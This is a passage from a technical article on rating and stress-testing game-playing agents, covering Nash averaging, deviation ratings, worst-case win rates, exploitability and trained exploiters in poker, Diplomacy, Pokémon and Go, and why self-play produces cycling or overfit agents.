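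That makes the Nash average the better tool for diagnosis. It estimates how an agent would do against only the best opponents in the table, and adding fifty weak agents wouldn't change it. The run-off is better for producing a final ranking, since few people would accept one in which X finished below opponents it almost always beats. However, adding a copy of an agent can change the run-off's result. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a second copy of C leaves A with the lowest average, so A drops out and B then beats both copies of C.

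Nash averaging can also be unstable. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump when the results barely change. If X won 49% of its games against the strong agents instead of 10%, the strong agents would still have all the weight, and a weak agent's Nash average would still be 25%. If X won 51%, all the weight would move to X and the weak agent's Nash average would fall to 2%, even though its own results were the same.

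### Rating methods from 2025 and 2026

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. Other games can have many separate equilibria, with no agreed way to choose between them. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a looser kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of the players' strategies, from which no player would gain on average by committing in advance to a single strategy. A strategy's rating is the average gain from switching to it, so no rating is above zero. The algorithm finds the distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the strategies with that gain, and repeats the process for the rest.

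Marris and colleagues prove that copying a strategy leaves deviation ratings unchanged, for any number of players. One of their motivating examples is a public leaderboard for language models, which they treat as a three-player game between two models and a prompt. Anyone could raise a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that suit it. In the invented tournament, with win rates as payoffs, the deviation ratings are 0 for a strong agent, −0.25 for a weak agent and −0.40 for X. Nash averaging gives the same order, so the advantage of deviation ratings is in games with more players.

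*Game Arena* applied a related game-theoretic method to Werewolf, an eight-player game in which two players secretly work against the rest. A model's raw win rate depends on both its skill and the roles it happens to draw, so the method uses about 31,000 games to estimate the model's contribution in each role separately. A single overall win rate wouldn't have shown that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both made negative contributions as the Seer, a player with private information to share.

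Soft Condorcet Optimization looks for the ranking that disagrees with as few individual results as possible. If one agent beats every other agent head-to-head (a Condorcet winner), the method is guaranteed to rank it first. Lanctot and colleagues found in their 2026 comparison that it did about as well as Elo on artificial data and significantly better on the Atari scores. For the invented tournament, it ranks X third and names the right favourite in every pairing. This is a good correction to the average, but a ranking gives only the order of the agents, so it doesn't show whether X loses 90% or 55% of its games to the strong ones.

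Other work keeps the ratings and adds a record of who counters whom. Lin extends the Bradley-Terry model with a Neural Rating Table and a Neural Counter Table, in which a neural network learns how playing styles interact. This should suit games with too many possible teams or decks to fill in a matchup table by hand.

In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) address incomplete matchup tables. Their data are people's comparisons of agents such as language models, and each person sees only a few agents. They look for a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a type of prompt, and treat every agent with some weight in that equilibrium as a winner. Small errors in an estimated table could make an ordinary equilibrium change sharply, so they add a penalty of strength κ, which makes the equilibrium unique and limits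 its shift to at most the table error divided by κ.

A stronger penalty gives a steadier answer but can shift weight to agents too weak to merit it. One penalty that Ma and colleagues suggest is κ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. With payoffs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the strong agents in the invented tournament keep all the weight until κ exceeds 1, when the weak agents begin to receive some. X receives none at that point because it does worse against the strong agents than the weak agents do.

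### A worst-case score for StarCraft agents

Few researchers publish a worst-case score next to a rating. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) does so for StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which two players build armies and fight over a map. The researchers trained agents only on records of human games, then tested them against the game's strongest built-in bot that doesn't cheat and six reference agents of their own.

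One reference agent, the offline actor-critic, learned to imitate human players and then to favour choices that led to wins. It beat the built-in bot in 98% of games, more than any other reference agent, but its "robustness" score was just 43%. During training, the researchers tested agents only against the built-in bot because this took far fewer resources.

The 43%, like the other robustness figures in the results table, must be the lowest win rate against the reference opponents, although the paper's text and formula both define robustness as one minus that rate. By that definition, an agent that won every game would score 0%. But in the table, the bot scores 3% and AlphaStar Final, an earlier agent that won all its games against the bot and has by far the highest rating, scores 100%.

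The win rates that Mathieu and colleagues quote from their matchup matrix point the same way. Three of the new agents beat the all-races version of an older agent, AlphaStar Supervised, in 90%, 93% and 90% of games. That older agent's lowest win rate should thus be about 7%, and the table gives it a robustness of 8%. The published formula would give about 93%. (The same appendix also prints the Elo formula with its sign reversed, so that the higher-rated player would be the underdog.)

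Some of the offline actor-critic's drop from 98% to 43% is expected, because it is facing much better opponents. The last column below gives each agent's win rate against the top-rated reference agent, as predicted from the published Elo ratings.

| Agent | Elo rating | Win rate against the bot | Lowest win rate | Prediction against the top-rated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with search | 1578 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
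| Emphatic offline actor-critic | 1563 | 97% | 43% | 48% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 | 98% | 43% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned behaviour cloning | 1485 | 95% | 36% | 37% |
| MuZero Supervised | 1425 | 92% | 30% | 29% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1380 | 88% | 25% | 24% |
| Built-in bot | 1000 | 50% | 3% | 3% |

An agent's win rate against the top-rated opponent can't be below its lowest win rate against any opponent. The offline actor-critic therefore won at least 43% of its games against the top-rated opponent. The prediction was 46%, so it fell short by at most 3 points. No agent in the table has a lowest win rate more than 5 points below the prediction. The table shows no collapse, although the 98% and 43% alone could easily have been misread as one.

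The result covers only a narrow range of opponents. All six reference agents share one design and learned from the same collection of human games, so they may well share weaknesses. Each win rate is also an average over the three playable races and the available maps, so a 50% result could combine 90% with one pair of races and 10% with another.

### Planet Wars and a poker table

The 2025 Planet Wars competition, in which programs send fleets of ships to capture planets, published each entrant's results against every opponent. SmarterAgent won 62.7% of its 4,346 games. It played some opponents 12 times and others up to 240, and its average win rate is 58.6% when all 32 opponents are weighted equally. It won at least 95% of its games against twelve opponents, but only 2 of 920 games against seven others.

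Judging by their names, those seven are four versions of one program and three of another, so they are effectively two strong opponents. Leaving them out raises SmarterAgent's average to 79.5%. Such a high average combined with almost no wins against the leaders looks a lot like X.

The results of another entrant, Team Agent Smith v4, suggest otherwise. It won 3 of 1,400 games against the same seven programs and lost 203 of 240 to SmarterAgent. If the odds from these two matchups multiply, SmarterAgent should win about 1.2% of its games against the seven, and it actually won 0.2%. The counts are tiny, but both percentages are what we would expect if the seven programs are far stronger. A worst-case score of 0% is not a collapse if the ratings predict a score close to 0%.

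A less conspicuous result is more suspicious. Team Agent Smith v4 won 76% of its games against gnn_prgcr, so the chain predicts that SmarterAgent would win about 95%. SmarterAgent won only 60 of 120 games, all of them from the first seat. The results of gnn_prgcr against the rest of the field would show whether it is a specialist or just a good program.

Grok 4's poker results in *Game Arena* are harder to diagnose. It came third of ten language models, winning 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It lost to both models ranked above it, GPT-5.2 and o3. Its best result was a 90% win rate against GPT-5 mini, which finished last and lost an average of 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands.

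GPT-5 mini lost a total of 854 over nine opponents. It won most of its matches against the two Gemini models, so if the other seven models took nearly all of that money, they averaged about 122 each. Grok 4's total winnings were 9 × 27.1, or 244, so even an average share of GPT-5 mini's losses would account for half of them. This resembles X's dependence on weak opponents, but match counts aren't enough to establish a collapse in poker, because a player who loses many matches narrowly and wins a few by a lot may be doing fine. Establishing one would require knowing how much money Grok 4 lost to GPT-5.2 and to o3.

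### Telling a real weakness from bad luck

An agent's worst-case score can suggest a weakness that isn't there, because the lowest of several measured win rates is likely to be low partly by chance. If an agent's true win rate is 50% against each of ten opponents and it plays each of them 100 times, the standard error on each measured win rate is 5 percentage points, and the lowest of the ten will average about 42%.

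The bias grows with the number of opponents and shrinks with the number of games. With a hundred equal opponents, the lowest rate averages between 37% and 38%. With ten opponents and 1,000 games each, it averages between 47% and 48%. A worst-case score from a small field therefore isn't directly comparable to one from a large field.

The usual way to compute error bars is bootstrapping: drawing many new samples from the recorded games and recomputing the score each time. *Game Arena* did this for its poker averages, resampling whole blocks of 100 hands because a model could use earlier hands in a block to adjust its play. Bootstrapping works well for an average, but applying it directly to a minimum makes the bias worse. Each new sample adds its own random variation, so the lowest resampled rate is on average below the lowest rate in the original data.

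A simple correction is to use different games for finding the worst opponent and for measuring the win rate against it. With 100 games per pairing, you can use 50 to find the opponent and the other 50 to estimate the win rate. In the example above, the second estimate would average the correct 50%. Splitting the data leaves a standard error of about 7 points, though, so it's better to play new games where possible. Another 400 games against the apparent worst opponent would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points.

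If nobody can play more games, a stricter threshold can limit false alarms. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% across ten opponents means allowing only a 0.5% chance per pairing, which puts the threshold at about 2.6 standard errors. An observed win rate would then have to fall below about 37% to count as evidence that the agent is worse than even against any opponent, and X's 10% is far below that.

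Most fields contain agents of different strengths, so a fixed threshold around 50% doesn't work. One can fit Elo ratings to the table, use them to simulate the tournament many times with the same number of games per pairing, and record the largest negative residual each time. An actual residual more negative than those recorded in 95% of the simulations would rarely occur by luck alone.

All of these calculations assume independent games. Many of the win counts in the Planet Wars results are exact multiples of 20, possibly because programs without any randomness repeated the same game in batches of 20. If so, SmarterAgent's 120 games against gnn_prgcr would contain as few as six separate results. Resampling or counting whole batches instead of single games would give a more realistic error bar.

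Luck also produces cycles. If three equal players each play one another once, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. *Hierarchy and ranking in pairwise sports contests* (2025) accounts for this by comparing the number of three-way cycles in sports such as tennis and fencing with the number in randomised versions of the same network of matches. The comparison is more demanding when the randomisation preserves how many connections each player has.

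A similar test applies to the size of a loop sum. The variance of an observed log-odds is roughly 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)) for *n* games and a win rate of *p*. With 100 games per pairing, the variances around the loop of X, a weak agent and a strong agent are about 0.51, 0.05 and 0.11, so the loop sum has a standard error of about 0.8. Most of this variance comes from X's games against the weak agent, because a 98% win rate means X lost only two of them. X's loop sum of 4.99 is still about six standard errors from zero.

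## How do you find a dangerous opponent who is not in the table?

An agent's heaviest defeat in a matchup table is only a lower bound on its exploitability, because a best response may beat it by much more. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested agents on Pokémon VGC, a tournament format in which each player brings six creatures and fights with four. In one test, eleven agents played 100 games per pairing with the same three teams, and the top-rated agent won at least 59 games against every opponent. The researchers then trained an exploiter against that agent. After 3 million training steps, the exploiter was winning about 100% of the time.

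You have to search for the opponent that does an agent the most damage, because adding stronger players to the table won't necessarily reveal it. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to train an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature game with a six-card deck. The agent lost 0.72 chips a hand to a program that played very close to equilibrium. It would have lost about 2.39 to a best response, the strategy that wins the most against that particular agent. The near-equilibrium program won only 30% of that amount because equilibrium play isn't tailored to an opponent's mistakes.

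### Computing the best response exactly

The search is easier if the agent's policy stays fixed. For the opponent, the agent's moves are then chance events, like the shuffle of the cards, so finding the best response becomes a one-player problem. In a small game, a computer can solve this problem by working backwards through the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves. At each of the opponent's final decisions, it finds the move that earns the most on average against the fixed policy. It then uses those values to find the best move at each earlier decision, back to the start of the game.

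When cards are hidden, the best response must choose the same move in all situations it cannot tell apart. The computer therefore averages each move's result over every hand the opponent might hold, weighting each hand by how likely the fixed policy was to play it this way, and picks the move with the highest average.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, by Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling, gives an example simple enough to work out by hand: a no-limit hold'em program that calls every bet. The opponent that beats it by the most waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if its hand is more likely than not to be ahead. That happens in half of all hands, and the opponent wins three quarters of those. With 200 big blinds at stake, its average gain is 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200, or 50 big blinds a hand. By comparison, a program that folded every hand would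 lose 0.75 big blinds a hand.

Exploitability also depends on the value of the game, which may be unknown if one seat has an advantage. Computing a best response from each seat and averaging the two results cancels out the value, because whatever one seat gains from the rules the other loses. In a small game, linear programming, a standard way of finding the best solution under linear constraints, can find the value itself. It finds the mixture of strategies with the highest worst-case result, which is an equilibrium strategy. Angliss and colleagues used it this way on tables of saved agents to decide how often a learner should face each one. An equilibrium of such a table is safe only against agents in the table, so it can't replace the search for a best response.

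In Leduc poker, the A2C agent had an exact exploitability of 2.39, slightly worse than the 2.37 of a player who moves at random. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, the figures were 0.79 and 0.78. Timbers and colleagues hadn't expected A2C to do well on this measure, but it's still striking that the agent was no safer in the worst case than random play after 100,000 games of training.

An exact test can also identify which part of a program is at fault. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used language models to write and improve programs that search ahead in games. One component guessed the opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's moves. Replacing a standard version of this component with the language models' version raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in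 Liar's Dice. Their explanation is that a worst-case opponent can choose moves that mislead the component. An ordinary tournament might never include such an opponent.

An exact best response is harder to compute in games with larger trees. It takes about 30 microseconds in Leduc poker and is barely feasible in heads-up limit hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points. Lisý and Bowling credit much of the progress in that game to the ability to measure exploitability, citing 2011 work by Johanson, Waugh, Bowling and Zinkevich. Measuring exploitability let researchers test design choices against an absolute standard instead of against one another's programs. But no-limit hold'em has about 10^160 decision points and Go about 10^170, so nobody can go through either tree.

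### A shortcut for poker

Lisý and Bowling's alternative for no-limit hold'em, local best response, plays ordinary hands against the fixed program and looks only one move ahead. At the start of a hand, it treats every two-card holding the program could have as equally likely. Each time the program acts, local best response checks how often the program would make that move with each holding and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

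To choose its own move, it assumes that if the opponent doesn't fold, nobody will bet again. Suppose the pot is *P*, staying in costs *c*, and local best response is considering a raise of *b*. If the opponent folds with probability *f*, and local best response wins with probability *w* when the opponent stays in, the raise is worth

*fP* + (1 − *f*) × [*w*(*P* + *b*) − (1 − *w*)(*c* + *b*)].

Suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is nothing to call, and local best response has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 chips. If local best response bets 10 chips, the opponent folds half the time, but when the opponent calls, the chance of winning drops to 30%. The bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5 chips, so it bets.

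Lisý and Bowling used this simple method to test two of the top three programs from the 2016 competition and two older entries from the University of Alberta. All four could be exploited for several big blinds a hand, about a hundred times the margins that decided the top three's matches with one another, which were less than 0.024 big blinds a hand. Each program would have been far less exploitable if it had folded every hand. Most of the weakness came from treating groups of similar hands as identical to simplify the game.

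Local best response follows the rules of poker, so it can't win more on average than the true best response. It may win a lot less, depending on which bets it can make and when. Against the program that always calls, whose exploitability is 50 big blinds a hand, it wins nothing if it can only fold or call. If it can also bet the size of the pot or all its chips, it wins 34, because it bets everything as soon as it is ahead and sometimes falls behind on later cards. If it can make those bets only in the last two betting rounds, it wins 49.

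### Training an exploiter

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb about poker. A more general approach is to have a learning algorithm play against the fixed agent until it finds a strategy that beats it. Timbers and colleagues used a neural network to guide a tree search, and trained the network on the search results. In games with hidden cards, the search samples the fixed agent's possible hands with the probabilities implied by that agent's policy. The learning algorithm's average winnings are then an estimate of the agent's exploitability.

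This method was first tested in games where the exact answer can be calculated. Against the A2C agents, it found 93% of the possible gain in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's Dice. It took 150 seconds in Leduc poker, about 5 million times as long as the exact calculation, so it makes sense only when the exact calculation is impossible. The runs in chess and Go used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day.

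In a simplified version of hold'em, the trained exploiter and local best response missed different weaknesses. Against a player who moves at random, the trained exploiter found 99% of the possible gain and local best response only 65%, since beating such a player requires planning several moves ahead. Against the player who always calls, the trained exploiter found 69% and local best response 99%, because that opponent behaves just as local best response assumes. Both methods give lower bounds, so it makes sense to run both and take the higher figure. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for hold'em programs, describes both tests.

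The Pokémon researchers trained exploiters against the top-rated agent in each of four tournaments, which used 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams. An exploiter that starts from random play may never beat a strong agent, and then it has no successes to learn from. They therefore started each exploiter from an agent that imitated human players. In the first three tournaments, this imitator had won only 4, 5 and 13 of its 100 games against the top-rated agent. After 3 million steps of training, the exploiters were winning about 100% against all four agents. (For an agent that uses several teams, the definition of exploitability takes the highest win rate over all pairings of teams, so it needn't lose every game with every team.)

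These agents played reasonably well. Angliss and colleagues tested the best one, which used a single team, against three human players. It won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships.

A score of 100% doesn't distinguish the four agents, and the same problem arises in chess and Go. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play is just as exploitable as an agent that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training the exploiter needs.

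### Equal in matches, unequal under attack

Exploiters can also reveal differences between agents that look equal in direct matches. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) studied Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays whatever its neural network recommends, without searching ahead. Rubin built an agent that samples possible versions of the hidden cards, simulates its own turn and the opponent's reply in each, and picks the plan with the best average result. Rubin then trained an exploiter against each agent for 250 rounds and averaged the last five evaluations.

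| Defender | Win rate against ByteRL | Attacker's final win rate | Attacker's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 samples | 50.5% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 samples | 56.6% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

ByteRL and the 16-sample agent look evenly matched in the table, but their results against the attacker differ by 28 points. The search agents under attack may have been somewhat better than ByteRL to begin with, though. Rubin measured both search agents' win rates against ByteRL with 64 samples, in matches where the agents didn't know the opponent's deck. Under attack they did know it, and in a separate test that knowledge raised the win rate against ByteRL to 59.6%.

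Rubin ran only one attack on each defender. A second run might well close or reverse the 7-point gap between the two search agents, but luck is unlikely to account for all 28 points. Both search agents still lost more often than they won. Rubin didn't attack the version of his agent that beat ByteRL under official match conditions.

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more training makes an agent harder to exploit in Liar's Poker. In this game, players each hold a few digits and bid on how often a digit appears in all the hands combined. The last bidder wins one unit from every other player if the bid is right and loses one to each of them if it is wrong. The researchers trained an agent called Solly by self-play and saved copies along the way. They then trained new exploiters against each copy, one for each seat, for a million steps.

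In the three-player game, the exploiter faced two copies of Solly. It won about 1.0 units a round against a version trained for only 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against much later versions. The maximum is 2 and breaking even is 0, so Solly had become much harder to exploit but was still losing steadily.

In the two-player game, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against the exploiter and lost 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. It had won 48% of 100 hands against very experienced human players, losing 4 units with a standard error of 10. The human sample is too small to show whether the exploiter did better against Solly than the humans did.

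### Attacking an agent that is too slow to attack

Training an exploiter takes a huge number of games, which is a problem when the agent takes a long time to choose each move. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) faced this problem with SearchBot in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. SearchBot plays no-press Diplomacy, a seven-player game of conquest and shifting alliances in which players can't talk to each other. It ranked in the top 2% of human players on a popular website, but needed at least a minute per turn even on its fastest settings.

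SearchBot is built on a faster network, the "blueprint", which imitates human players. The researchers trained one exploiter against six copies of the blueprint and another against six copies of a network that imitated SearchBot. The exploiters scored at least 54% of the points against the blueprint and at least 42% against the imitation, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. Gray and colleagues say that SearchBot itself is almost certainly less exploitable than its imitation, which is a weaker player. That's plausible, but nobody measured how exploitable SearchBot is.

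In a direct test of SearchBot, the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention played 35 games, each against six copies of one of three bots. They averaged 39.1% against an older bot called DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. They always faced the bots in that order, so any benefit from practice should have been greatest against SearchBot.

Human testers can miss a lot. Two of the best players in the world scored 22.5% against the blueprint, while the trained exploiter scored at least 54%. The players' failure against SearchBot is good evidence that experts can't beat it within a few dozen games, but weak evidence that no strategy can.

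### What a failed attack proves

If a fixed exploiter keeps beating a fixed agent in new games, the agent has a weakness, however the exploiter learned to win. If an exploiter fails, either the agent is strong or the search for an exploiter was poor, and you can't tell which from the win rate alone.

In a chess experiment, Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and used an exploiter to attack copies saved at different stages. The exploiter beat the copy saved after 50,000 training batches but none of those saved after 100,000 or more. These failures don't show that the later copies were robust, because the finished agent could beat Stockfish, a freely available chess program, only up to level 5. The exploiter probably failed because it started from scratch and couldn't find a first win to learn from.

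Even a successful exploiter may be far from the best. In Diplomacy, Gray and colleagues also tested BRBot, a program that picks the move with the highest expected score on the assumption that everyone else follows the blueprint. It scored 69.3% against six copies of the blueprint, well above the trained exploiter's 54%. (The blueprint played more randomly against the trained exploiter, which may explain part of the difference.)

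A failed attack is stronger evidence that an agent is robust if the same method has succeeded elsewhere. Before testing his own agent, Rubin repeated a published attack on ByteRL and got almost the same result, 90.1% against the original 90.4%. In Liar's Poker, the exploiter succeeded against the early version of Solly, which showed that the method could find weaknesses. An exploiter with layers four times as large did no better. That makes it less likely that the exploiter's network was too small, but another learning algorithm might still do better.

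An exploiter's peak win rate is partly luck, like an agent's lowest win rate in a table, so the exploiter should be tested again in new games. It also matters what weakness the exploiter uses. When Timbers and colleagues attacked their version of AlphaZero in Go, the exploiter learned to win almost every game through a quirk in the scoring. AlphaZero rated its position as won and passed while the board still held stones that human players would have removed as dead. The software counted those stones as alive, so the exploiter won. Passing was a real error under the rules in force, but human players would have scored the same games as wins for AlphaZero.

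### Would a real opponent get this much practice?

No ordinary opponent gets to play millions of games against an agent that never changes. Some of these tests also use information no opponent would have. Local best response checks what the program would do with every possible hand, and the Diplomacy exploiters started as copies of the networks they attacked. If an agent will meet each opponent only a few times, its results against such an exploiter may be far worse than any it gets in practice.

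People can practise against an agent that stays the same for months. The Pokémon agent won some games against the expert, but the researchers found that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. If the program is public, anyone can download it and train against it, as researchers did with superhuman Go programs. Gray and colleagues add that a very successful bot may change how other people play. Some players copy its style, which gives everyone else a reason to learn how to beat that style. Opponents may then exploit a weakness that nobody previously had a reason to look for.

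How much exploitability matters therefore depends on how much practice an opponent is likely to get. The exploiter's final win rate doesn't show how much practice it needed, but a graph of its win rate during training can. Rubin's attack on ByteRL reached 90% within the first 50 of its 250 rounds, so most of the training was unnecessary. An agent that resisted the exploiter for 200 rounds before losing just as badly would have the same final score but be much safer against opponents with limited time to practice.

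## Why does training produce such agents?

After 100,000 games of Leduc poker, the A2C agent in the last section was no safer in the worst case than a random player. This can happen even when training works, because reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to win more against its training opponents. A policy can improve a lot at that without getting any better against an opponent it has never played.

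### Overfitting to the training opponents

An agent that trains against a fixed set of opponents moves towards a best response to that set, and best responses are extreme even when the opponents' mistakes are tiny. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who throws rock 34% of the time, and paper and scissors 33% each, is playing almost perfectly, but the best response is to throw paper every time. That strategy gains only 0.01 a round and has an exploitability of 1, but if no opponent in training switches to scissors, the agent is never punished for it.

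Johanson and colleagues measured how badly such responses do against other opponents in heads-up limit hold'em. For each of seven programs, they recorded up to 5 million hands, estimated how often the program took each action in a simplified version of the game, and computed a best response to that estimate. They then played each response against all seven programs and against CFR5, a program close to equilibrium. The table gives some of the results in thousandths of a small bet per hand; for comparison, a player who always folds loses 750.

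| | Against A60 | Against A80 | Against PsOpti4 | Against CFR5 | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to A60 | +2170 | −701 | −442 | −620 | −142 |
| Response to A80 | −557 | +1048 | −312 | −331 | −148 |
| Response to PsOpti4 | −227 | −231 | +137 | −210 | −129 |
| CFR5 | +93 | +41 | +36 | 0 | +56 |

The response to A60 wins an enormous amount from A60 but loses to every other program. A60 is weak, yet all six responses to other programs lose to it. Even a small change in the opponent can reduce a response's winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it ran, but the response to S1399 won about 30% less from S1239 than the response to S1239 did.

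The response to A60 would also look like the best agent if a second copy of A60 joined the eight opponents. The response's average would rise from −142 to +115, while CFR5's would rise only from +56 to +60.

Self-play might reduce overfitting, because the opponent changes as the agent learns. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) tested this with pairs of agents that learned together. In its laser tag game, two agents move around a small map, see only part of it, and score a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The researchers ran the same training several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired the first player from one run with the second player from another, so that each agent faced an unfamiliar opponent trained the same way as its usual one.

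The proportional loss is (*D* − *O*)/*D*, where *D* is the average reward of pairs that trained together and *O* is the average reward of pairs from different runs. On the smallest map, the reward fell from 30.44 to 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest, it fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7%. (The published loss for the middle map is 62.5%, but the rewards printed beside it give 60.7%.) In two other games, about collecting apples and reaching a destination, the loss was at most about 2%. The researchers suggest that agents in those games don't need to coordinate.

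The unfamiliar opponents were trained the same way, so the drop in reward can't be due to facing stronger opponents. The drop is good evidence that agents come to depend on their training partners. It is weaker evidence of collapse, because the reward is the sum of both agents' scores and an agent loses no points when it is hit. A lower total may only mean that agents hit each other less often when they haven't trained together.

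In two-player zero-sum games, self-play avoids this kind of overfitting if it reaches a Nash equilibrium. The resulting policy is safe against any opponent, including those it never trained against, so an agent that collapses in such a game must have stopped short of equilibrium. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, explain that this guarantee does not extend to games with more players, and they give a three-player example.

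In their game, player 0 can relax or defend, and players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. Suppose a successful attack takes one point from its victim. When players 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel out, so player 0 can safely relax and everyone scores 0. This is an equilibrium. If only player 1 switches to attacking player 0, it gains nothing, because it takes a point from player 0 but loses one to player 2. But if both attack player 0, player 0 loses two points. Defending would not have lowered player 0's score, yet self-play could settle on relaxing, since neither opponent gains by punishing it alone.

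MacQueen and Wright also cite DORA, a Diplomacy agent that learned by self-play and did well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that play like humans. Self-play has still worked well in poker with several players. MacQueen and Wright's experiments suggest that the strategies it learns in poker stay in a part of the game that behaves much like a collection of two-player games.

### Cycling and forgetting

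Training can also cycle through the same strategies. This happens in rock-paper-scissors if a developer starts with an agent that always throws rock and then repeatedly trains a best response to the latest version.

| Version | Policy | Score against the previous version | Score against the one before that | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always rock | | | 1 |
| 2 | Always paper | +1 | | 1 |
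| 3 | Always scissors | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | Always rock | +1 | −1 | 1 |

Each version beats the one before it, but version 4 is the same as version 1, and exploitability never falls. If the developer tests each version only against the previous one, the agent appears to improve every time. In a game where each new version beats the last 90% of the time, Elo ratings based only on those matches would rise by 382 points per version, even though training keeps cycling through the same versions. Testing the newest version against all the older ones would reveal the cycle.

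A neural network can go through the same process gradually. As it adapts to the current opponent, it may lose habits it needed against earlier ones, and training doesn't reveal the loss because the network no longer plays them. Lanctot and colleagues describe several training methods as one procedure with different weights on past versions. Repeated best response trains only against the last version, ordinary self-play trains against the current one, and fictitious play weights all past versions equally. Under the first two, the agent isn't penalized for losing to older versions. DeepMind added exploiters to the training of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, partly to deal with cycles.

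There is some evidence of drift in gin rummy. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) graded small agents by their win rates against a hand-written expert program that the agents never trained against. Training against a pool of past versions, with no schedule for introducing harder opponents, broke down after about ten million steps. In nine runs with frequent tests, the best saved version's win rate against the expert program was on average 2.5 percentage points higher than the last version's.

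That second result may be mostly luck. If ten saved versions of an agent all had a true win rate of about 30% and each played 600 test games, the best score would be about 3 points higher than the last version's on average. The breakdown is better evidence that something went wrong, though it doesn't show whether the agents were cycling or had stopped learning.

### The spinning top

Rock-paper-scissors is purely a cycle, and nobody gets better at it by practising against a player who throws each move equally often. Most games that people enjoy do reward practice, and *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes a common shape for them. The shape arranges every possible strategy by height, with stronger ones higher up, and its width at each height represents how much the strategies there beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to play perfectly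 or to lose to everyone, but a huge number of ways to be mediocre, so the shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long cycles of strategies exist in any game where players can exchange enough information before the result is settled. In Go, for example, each player could spend the opening placing stones on one half of the board, in an order that encodes an identification number. After reading each other's numbers, both players look up in a table which of them should resign. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Half a board allows enough different orders for a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even noughts and crosses can contain any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies.

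These are ridiculous ways to play Go, and Czarnecki and colleagues say people are unlikely to use them. The proof shows that cycles exist somewhere below the top level of play, but a training method might never come near them.

The researchers looked for the shape among more sensible strategies in nine games, including Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most games, they generated about 1,000 agents by running two standard search methods with different search depths and random seeds, and added some agents that tried to lose. They played all the agents against one another and sorted them by Nash clustering. This method finds the equilibrium mixture for the matchup table, puts every agent with some weight in that mixture into the first cluster, removes those agents, and repeats with the rest. Large clusters indicate a lot of cycling. The clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank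 towards the weakest and strongest agents.

The agents all came from a few sources, so the result may not hold for other kinds of agent. Even in Go on a 3×3 board, some cycling remained at the highest level of strength. Games that theorists invented for study can have quite different shapes. In Blotto, for example, where players divide a force among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as strength increased.

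Data from human games also support this, and they don't depend on how researchers generate agents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the spinning-top shape in every year it examined, with the most cycling at Elo ratings between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform.

The spinning top implies very little about collapse for an agent like X in the invented tournament. Nash clustering puts the strong agents in the first cluster, X in the second and the weak agents in the third, which is an ordinary arrangement. X is unusual because of how heavily it beats the weak agents and loses to the strong ones, but the spinning top describes only who beats whom.

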